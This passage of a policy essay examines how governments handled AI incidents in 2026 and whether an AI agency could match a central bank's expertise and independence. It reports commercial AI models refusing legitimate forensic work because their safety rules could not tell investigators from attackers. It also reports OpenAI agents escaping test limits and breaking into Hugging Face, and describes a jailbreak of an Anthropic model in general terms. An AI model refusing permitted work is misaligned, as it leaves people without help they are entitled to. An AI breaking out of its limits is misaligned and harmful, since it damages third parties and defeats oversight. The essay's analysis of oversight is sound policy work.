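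As far as the public record shows, the government learned of the attack after it was over. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said on 16 July that the company had reported the break-in to law enforcement, but it could not yet name the attacker. OpenAI could not have told officials about its role before 20 July. On 23 July a White House official said Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had received a briefing, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). On 31 July House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were still asking OpenAI for a briefing.

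By Hugging Face's dates, the attack lasted five days, about the same as the time between Lehman's bankruptcy and the guarantee of money market funds. An agency with powers like the Fed's would have had time to act if it had known about the attack. In 2008 officials could see AIG's credit rating fall, and the company needed money that only they could provide. A firm running out of cash has a strong reason to tell its central bank. OpenAI needed nothing from the government, and for a week after the attack it did not know it had anything to report.

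The law did not require a report either. California requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. But a state official said in August that this incident did not meet the threshold, and KQED notes that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The state was mainly concerned with much larger harms. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Even if the law had applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report what it found on 20 July.

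Hugging Face also lost access to some expertise when it needed it. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but the models' safety rules blocked the work because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers. It switched to a model run on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally take days. A public agency could arrange access to suitable models beforehand, much as banks can pledge collateral to a central bank before they need a loan.

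This is only one case, and officials would notice an attack that shut down hospitals much sooner. They might still depend on the developer to find out what had caused it. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack relied on records that OpenAI gave them, and Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that every major AI lab faced it (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

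At least one other lab had similar incidents. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and found three cases since April in which its models had entered other companies' systems without permission, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). An outside contractor had mistakenly given Anthropic's models internet access, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out.

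## What happened when US officials intervened over AI models in 2026?

The government seems to have known nothing about the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 until it was over. In other cases that year, officials had some warning and acted before anyone reported serious harm. Those cases are a fairer test of the precedent claim, which is that governments can respond quickly to an AI emergency if the experts and legal powers are already in place.

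| Date in 2026 | What worried officials | What they did | Legal power they used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software | Warned the heads of large banks in private | None |
| 12 June | Someone had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model | Barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law |
| Late June | Possible misuse of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to limit the release | None |
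| 2 December | AI companies had found weaknesses in widely used encryption | Urged operators of classified and military networks to replace it sooner | Mostly advice, alongside existing purchasing rules |

### The bank meeting in April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. In tests the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a small group of companies, including Apple, Amazon and JPMorgan, so that they could repair important software before other developers built similar models.

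The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Fed chair Jerome Powell called the heads of some of America's largest banks to the Treasury to make sure they knew of the danger and were protecting their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) named the heads of Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo among those called in at short notice. JPMorgan's chief executive could not attend. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting on television.

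Banks had reason to worry because, in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos broke into a web browser in a way that would let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence signalled a risk to the whole financial system, rather than a continuation of the administration's dispute with Anthropic. Three days later, Canada's central bank met the country's large lenders to discuss Mythos.

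The officials acted quickly, but Anthropic had made that easy by briefing the government before its announcement. They needed no legal authority to give a warning. The Fed's examiners know how banks work, but the warning about the model relied on a private briefing from the company that built it. Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". But Anthropic had already decided against a public release after its own tests, so the meeting did not show what officials could do if a developer disagreed with them.

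The officials also left no public account of what they told the banks. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* criticises the meeting for producing no rules, written record or public statement. If hackers broke into one of the banks next year and its shareholders sued the directors for ignoring Bessent's warning, neither side could easily prove what the warning was or what the bank should have done about it.

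The essay proposes that regulators set out when such meetings are needed and who must attend, including large energy and healthcare organisations. Officials would send a confidential summary to everyone who came, and each company's board would record its response. Officials might speak less freely if they knew a court could later demand the summary. The essay's answer is that the banks' lawyers are already writing their own versions of the warning, which officials can't correct. This seems right, and a summary would have taken little time. When Paulson called the heads of nine banks to Washington in October 2008, they signed terms that auditors could examine afterwards.

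### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in early June. It was built on the same technology as Mythos, with filters that passed questions about hacking or biology to a less capable model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic planned to offer it only to selected organisations.

The dispute began when someone found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives each side's account. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it could help make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused.

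Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the company argued that applying this standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases.

The dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted less than three weeks:

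- 12 June, 5:21 p.m. in Washington: Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. This included people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff.
- Later that evening: Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.
- 16 June: Bloomberg published the letter, which the government had kept secret.
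- 18 June: Members of the House wrote to Lutnick about what they called a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026)).
- 26 June: Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.
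- 30 June: The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Fable 5 became available again worldwide.

The letter of 12 June gave no notice period. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's customers had not heard the government's concerns beforehand, though Anthropic had, if Sacks is right. By Anthropic's count, the affected product had hundreds of millions of users.

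The partial release covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, listed what Anthropic agreed to before Lutnick lifted the rest of the controls:

- Look for security risks and deal with them.
- Work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models.
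- Report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. An order about two models therefore gave the Commerce Department continuing influence over models Anthropic had not yet built.

### Whether officials understood the risk

Public evidence does not establish how dangerous the jailbreak was. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, so it had a financial reason to keep Fable 5 on the market. That makes its reported warning more credible. But if GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, barring people from only Fable 5 would have achieved little. Rozenshtein also notes reports that the government did not plan to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

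Officials and developers also had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Bove reports that after the order, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scoring system and response plan. Bank regulators in 2008 at least agreed on what to measure, although they sometimes misread a firm's capital, as they did with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

The Commerce Department does not seem to have sought much advice from other agencies either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). A review might have taken time that officials thought they lacked, but skipping one can cause problems. In September 2008, the Treasury announced its guarantee of money market funds without consulting the FDIC, and had to narrow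 it after the FDIC and the banks objected that it would draw away deposits.

The Commerce Department's order also had drawbacks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so it may have shut out some of the people best able to fix the jailbreak.

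### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's legal argument depended on several steps, and the later ones are the weakest.

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of sensitive technology, including technology with civilian uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security runs the detailed rules.
2. Under those rules, the bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company at once, without public rulemaking. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.
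3. The letter cited a rule meant to keep technology away from military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It also cited a part of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.
4. An export need not cross a border. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a French engineer in its own office, the law can treat this as an export to France. Lawyers call it a "deemed export".
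5. A deemed export requires the company to "release" technology or source code to the foreign person. For the order to work as written, letting someone put questions to Fable 5 had to count as releasing it.

The second step was ordinary. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes "is informed" letters as a familiar tool but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The third step is harder to defend because the rule concerned particular countries, while the order covered all foreign citizens except US lawful permanent residents. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick never identified a military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

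The last step is the most doubtful. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that make it work, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Handing the weights to a foreign national would probably be a release. But someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends questions to Anthropic's computers and receives only the answers, not the weights.

The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law did not cover such use.

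The Commerce Department could reply that users can extract much of what makes a model valuable through distillation, in which a rival company sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software, which companies usually sell as object code, a form that computers can run but people can't easily read. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to the original source code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of recovering source code isn't enough to make something a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation would be.

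Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, took a more favourable view, calling the legal framework at least plausible on its face. One possible argument was that the model's answers could be controlled technology, for instance if they explained how to build software for cyberattacks. But Rozenshtein was writing on 15 June, the day before the letter became public. The letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers, so this argument helps the government less. Rozenshtein also doubted that remote use was an export, so the two disagree only slightly. The department probably had the power to restrict the weights, but it had a much weaker legal basis for banning foreigners from asking Fable 5 questions.

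A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It argued that using a model is not a release, and that Fable's answers are informational material, which some related laws protect from government controls. The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later, after negotiating with Anthropic and before the case could have got very far. The order ended even faster than the emergency measures of 2008, and the court had no more influence on it while it lasted than courts had on those measures.

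### How the order compares with 2008

Lutnick's reading of export law resembles the US Treasury's use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund. In both cases, officials applied a power with a narrow purpose to a problem that earlier lawmakers had not considered. Britain's freeze of Landsbanki's assets is a closer match in another respect, because it also restricted an unwilling business instead of offering it help.

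| | Money market guarantee, 2008 | Landsbanki freeze, 2008 | Anthropic order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the power | Steadying the dollar | Stopping foreigners from harming Britain's economy or people | Keeping sensitive technology from foreign militaries and spies |
| Who had to agree | The Treasury Secretary and the president | The UK Treasury, then Parliament within 28 days | The Commerce Department |
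| Was it public from the start? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could the firm refuse? | Yes | No | No |
| How long it lasted | One year | Eight months | 18 days |

The June order stretched the wording of the law further than the Landsbanki freeze did, and probably about as far as the money market guarantee did. It also had the weakest checks of the three. Lutnick withdrew it quickly, but the letter didn't require him to. A limit like Parliament's 28-day one would have been a useful safeguard if the talks with Anthropic had failed.

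The order came from a political department led by Lutnick, a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss at will. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

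This history made the order hard to judge on its merits. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote online that the order could be a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and that it was "cartoonish" either way. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought it on itself, arguing that if a company keeps describing its product as a weapon, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Both points can be true, since officials had reason to act on Anthropic's own warnings and, because of the feud, a motive to act harshly.

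Political control is a bigger problem when officials restrict one named company, because outsiders need to trust that those officials would have treated a friendlier company the same way. The US Treasury was just as political in 2008, but hardly anyone objected to its guarantee of money market funds, which was open to a whole industry and helped the firms that joined.

### The request to OpenAI

The administration took a different approach to OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. In late June it asked the company to limit the release, and OpenAI agreed to start with a preview for government-approved partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", Sobhan reported. OpenAI planned a wider release in the following weeks.

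An executive order Trump signed that month had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. OpenAI could therefore formally refuse, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market in one evening. Officials got much of what a binding order would have given them without needing a legal basis for one, and a company that agrees to a request has little to challenge in court.

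### The encryption warning in December

In December officials had to describe a danger in public without helping anyone exploit it. Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. In the preceding months, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of this mathematics. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when (Anthropic 2026). They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

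The government spoke first, on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. This encryption is designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, and its different mathematics does not share the newly found weaknesses. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the advisory told operators to list the algorithms they use and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, add that it suggested longer keys for some older methods as a stopgap.

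The NSA was in a hurry even though nobody had shown a practical attack, because adversaries were already storing encrypted messages to read later. If a spy copies a message in 2026 that needs to stay secret until 2040, and an attack on its encryption becomes practical in 2030, the spy can read it then. Replacing the encryption in 2031 will not protect that message.

The same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said jointly that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies backed the call to upgrade. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Britain's cyber agency, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and also saw no immediate threat.

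These messages were consistent, since a threat can be years away and still require work now. But many people heard only that the government wanted immediate action and would not say why. Anthropic had added to the confusion two days earlier by publishing a separate, impractical attack on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Bitcoin fell sharply. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), by 5 December an American official was assuring reporters that bank accounts were safe and nobody needed to hoard food. The policy did not meet the standard Paulson had set for his staff in 2008, that any policy should be easy for markets to understand.

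In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) was especially critical of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that sets civilian encryption standards. Soghoian noted that NIST posted a single short statement on 3 December, named no algorithms and did not link to the statement from its home page. Experts had to guess what was wrong from the NSA's guidance. One inferred that the problem was an attack on a widely used kind of elliptic-curve encryption, and another had heard the same from a source. Soghoian feared that the uncertainty would push organisations into rushed upgrades that could knock important systems offline.

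Some secrecy was justified, as it was when the Bank of England hid its loans to Royal Bank of Scotland in October 2008. If officials had named the algorithm, attackers would have known where to look. But if outside experts could work out within two days which algorithm it probably was, so could a foreign intelligence service. The silence may have confused ordinary organisations more than it slowed capable attackers.

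The events of December still fit the precedent claim better than those of June. The government employed people who understood the mathematics, NIST had been publishing replacement standards since 2024, and an executive order in June had already set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for upgrading the most important federal systems. Under an older rule, new national security systems had to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Agencies could set requirements for government systems, but they could only encourage most private companies to follow them.

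It is unclear how quickly the agencies acted, because the companies have not said when they reported the weaknesses. The remedy also takes far longer than a central bank loan, which the Fed could make in minutes by crediting an account. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027, even after bringing the work forward by several years.

Relying on the NSA's expertise also has a drawback that relying on the Fed's did not, because the NSA spies on foreign communications and can benefit from keeping a weakness secret. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses. There is no public evidence that it did, but outsiders cannot check. If it did know, it could have started the upgrade years earlier.

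## Could an AI agency be as expert and independent as a central bank?

Chatham House's advice to invest in AI safety institutes assumes that governments can build AI agencies as capable as central banks were in 2008, but no government has done so yet. Britain's institute has expert staff but no legal powers. The European Union's office has strong powers, but most of them took effect only in August 2026. The American centre has little money, no powers over developers and no permanent head.

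### The three existing bodies

| | US centre | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Small, with recent departures | More than 100 technical staff | About 125 in 2025, across all its work |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | £66 million | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary, often before release | The law lets it demand access |
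| Powers over developers | None | None | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and measures to restrict or withdraw a model |
| Who controls it | The Commerce Department | The science department | The European Commission |

The American body began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump has told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Its budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

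CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and replaced him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, NIST, would fill in. He was still doing both jobs in November. By then a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

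The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that someone had ordered the centre to stop releasing its findings on frontier models. This matters because the 2009 stress tests calmed investors only when regulators published the results for each bank.

In June, a House committee advanced a bill to strengthen the centre by writing it into law and authorising its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year, FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported.

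Britain's AI Security Institute is much better equipped, and says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources. Companies let it test leading models before release, but they can stop doing so, which gives the institute a reason to avoid upsetting them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow.

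Under the EU's AI Act, the EU AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model without the developer's consent, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. But the office also promotes AI research and use, so only some of its staff work on the most capable models. It is also part of the Commission, a political body, and has no treaty protection comparable to the European Central Bank's.

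### Why the experts work for the companies

The Federal Reserve Board employs more than 400 PhD economists, and the Fed system has over 20,000 staff. The Fed pays them from its own income, so Congress cannot cut their budget in an annual spending bill. Its examiners have a legal right to inspect the banks they supervise.

An AI agency would find it harder to hire experts than a central bank does. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Mark Thomas, 2026) estimates that a very good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. At that rate, the American centre's whole budget would pay for ten engineers and leave nothing for computers. Obernolte's $100 million could pay for 50 and leave $50 million for everything else. Some people will give up a great deal of money to work for the public, as the British institute's staff presumably do.

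Testing is expensive too. The British institute warned in July that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). For example, a model that fails to break into a network when an agency gives it $100 of computing time might succeed for a criminal who spends $10,000.

Money alone would not give an agency all the expertise it needs, because much of it comes from building and running the newest models. Central bankers learn how markets work partly by trading in them every day. No public agency trains frontier models, and an outsider usually sees one only when it is nearly finished. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes companies granting access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen was previously the National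 Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

An agency could recruit from AI companies, but this creates conflicts of interest, or at least the suspicion of them. When the Commerce Department dropped Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, it said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Anyone with Burns's experience would probably have worked for a company that the centre has to test.

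Even the Fed had to hire firms such as BlackRock to value assets in 2008, so the gap between an AI agency and a central bank is smaller than it looks. But the Fed could judge most of what it bought, and it had its own staff to rely on. An AI agency with $10 million a year would depend on AI companies for both the facts and the people who can interpret them.

### What the Supreme Court decided on 29 June

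Congress could give an AI agency more money, but it can no longer freely give the agency's leaders the job protection that Fed governors have. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court issued two rulings on such protection.

*Trump v. Slaughter* concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition. By law, the president could dismiss its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed two in 2025 because keeping them was "inconsistent" with his administration's priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

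The Court ruled for the president, six to three. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that, in the Court's view, the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so he must be able to dismiss those who use it on his behalf. The Court held that the FTC uses this power when it makes binding rules, investigates companies and imposes penalties. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the FTC's members from dismissal.

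In August 2025, Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denied. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court refused by five votes to four to let the dismissal take effect while the case continued. It held that the Fed's governors could keep their protection because the country has a long tradition of independent central banks that set monetary policy. It also held that Cook was entitled to notice and a chance to respond.

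The decision does not fully secure Cook's position. The Court did not decide whether the allegations would justify dismissing her, and Trump indicated that he would keep trying to remove her, according to Semafor's *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor*.

For a new AI agency, the outcome depends on what Congress asks it to do:

- **Licensing, fining or halting:** An agency that could approve models, punish developers or order a shutdown would almost certainly exercise executive power. The president could dismiss its leaders at will.
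- **Testing and advising only:** The Court left room for bodies that exercise no executive power, so Congress might be able to protect the leaders of an agency that only tests models and publishes results.
- **Testing with a right of entry:** If the agency could force a company to hand over a model, a court might treat this as an investigation, which was one of the FTC's executive functions.

Congress therefore probably has to choose between an agency with power over companies and one whose leaders the president cannot dismiss. It cannot avoid this choice by giving the job to the Fed. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* quotes the Court as saying that Congress may not assign the Fed regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy". The power to test whether AI models can help with biological weapons would surely be one of these.

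Congress could still give an agency other kinds of independence by providing a steady income, requiring it to publish its findings and protecting its civil servants. The rulings did not directly address protections for civil servants, but Jones Day expects challenges to those too.

These limits are American. Britain's Parliament could create an AI regulator with protected leaders by passing an ordinary law.

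### Whether the Fed's emergency lending is protected

The exception for the Fed rests on monetary policy, and it is unclear how much of the Fed's crisis work the exception covers. In dissent, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether all the Fed's existing regulatory powers are connected closely enough to monetary policy to qualify, and whether the others survive because they are old.

There is a good historical case that emergency lending belongs with monetary policy. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the last time the country gave up on an independent central bank, an era of "ruinous financial panics" followed and led to the Fed's creation in 1913, according to NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure* (2026). Lending to banks in a panic was one of the main reasons for creating the Fed. Such loans also create money, which makes them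 hard to separate from monetary policy in practice. The Fed's emergency lending power, Section 13(3), dates from 1932.

The case for independence is weaker for some of the Fed's actions under Section 13(3), such as taking four-fifths of AIG or lending to cities, which look more like a government deciding whom to help. Since 2010 the Treasury Secretary, whom the president can dismiss, has had to approve such programmes. This partly answers the constitutional objection because the president can block a loan, but he still cannot order the Fed to make one.

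Lending to sound banks is therefore very likely within the exception, while support for particular companies or cities is open to challenge. If a court objected, it might strike down the power but leave the governors' protection in place. Bank supervision may be at greater risk than lending because it is less closely tied to interest rates. Supervision includes the stress tests, which are the best evidence for having an independent tester.

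### A private regulator modelled on FINRA

One proposed way round *Slaughter* is to put the experts in a private organisation, where the president could not dismiss them. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms have to join and fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it.

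Thomas proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026, and Google published its own version in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body that he hoped would be working by the end of the year. A few days later Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under which the new regulator would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it.

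Nadella of Microsoft, Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's version. They had reason to prefer it to more orders like the one against Anthropic in June. But by early December no such body existed, and the administration had turned to voluntary commitments.

Thomas gives the most detailed account of how it could work. Membership would be compulsory for any developer of a model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, a threshold that only a handful of models have reached. A charge on companies that sell computing power would pay for the body, so no single developer could threaten to withdraw its funding. Its staff would test models before developers deployed them, even for internal use. If a developer disputed a result, the case would go through these steps:

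1. The staff and the developer would try to agree on a remedy.
2. If they failed, the body would hold a formal hearing and make a decision.
3. The developer could appeal to the body's board, most of whose members would be independent of the industry.
4. It could then appeal to the government supervisor.
5. Finally, it could go to a federal court.

Only the board could remove its own members, so the president could not dismiss them or the engineers who found a problem. But the president could dismiss the supervisor's leaders. The supervisor would have to approve every rule, because the Constitution does not let Congress give a private group the power to make binding rules without government control. The people who do the testing would therefore have much more independence than the supervisor, which would have the final say. Thomas would make an expanded CAISI the supervisor, since the SEC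 knows little about cyber or biological threats.

Thomas argues that a private body is needed because Congress does not pay civil servants $1 million or exempt agencies from the usual rulemaking procedures. Thomas is right about the salary, but Congress has already freed some agencies from other limits. The FDIC, for example, gets its funding from bank premiums and sets its own pay scales. A government agency could have some of the advantages Thomas wants, though perhaps not enough to compete with AI companies.

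### Capture and drift

The danger is that the industry would control its own regulator. Nguyen and colleagues compare the idea to credit ratings before 2008, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. The agencies gave high ratings to mortgage securities that later failed.

A board with an independent majority is meant to prevent this, but the majority can be thin. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. If two public governors regularly sided with the industry, the industry would win votes 12 to 10. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a board's loyalties can gradually shift in this way. They would use only non-industry money to fund the work of defining "safe", but would let companies pay for shared testing equipment.

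Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research centre, worries more about the opposite outcome. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026), he presents the history of stock exchange regulation as a warning. In 1934 Congress left the exchanges to govern themselves under light supervision. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC later in the 1930s, compared government power to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. After the exchanges performed poorly, Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975, and the private bodies came to work like branches of the government.

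Courts may also require government review of a private AI regulator's decisions. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI regulator that blocked a model could cost a company billions of dollars, so judges would probably demand at least as much review. Each review would slow the regulator down, and speed is one of the main reasons for making it private.

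Nguyen and colleagues describe a version of this problem that FINRA never had. A test that shows how to attack a power grid is a national security secret. Intelligence agencies would want to control such findings, and without clear limits the body could become one of their branches. They suggest deciding in advance which results to publish, which to give only to the developer and which to classify.

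Frazier would split the work among several private testers, each supervised by the agency that already handles the relevant danger, such as the health department for biology. The government would still decide whether to punish a company or block a model. This arrangement fits the constitutional limits better than a single powerful private body would. But it would spread scarce experts across more organisations, and a single model can be dangerous in several ways. Competing testers might also attract business by being lenient, a risk Frazier recognises by proposing a common minimum standard.

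### The White House Accord

What the administration actually adopted in 2026 was weaker than any of these plans. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They agreed to four layers of control, as described in Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

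- Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- An internal team that checks the controls.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- A committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves.

The arrangement had no dates at first. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no deadline requires the auditors to finish any work. The auditors may also start a month before the standards exist.

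Each company chooses its own auditor, which repeats the problem with credit ratings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain if the government required accreditation, but the question is fair. The administration has not said how it will check that the companies keep their promises.

The task force that agreed the dates is not independent of the president. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the FTC's chairman is a vice chair. It still has some informal influence. In October it told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Outside auditors could give the government information it lacked during the Hugging Face attack, but only if someone requires them to pass it on.

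### What bank stress tests suggest

Supporters of an independent AI agency can point to the stress tests that regulators have run on banks since 2009. Regulators check whether a bank could survive a severe recession, which is similar to testing an AI model for dangerous abilities before anyone misuses it.

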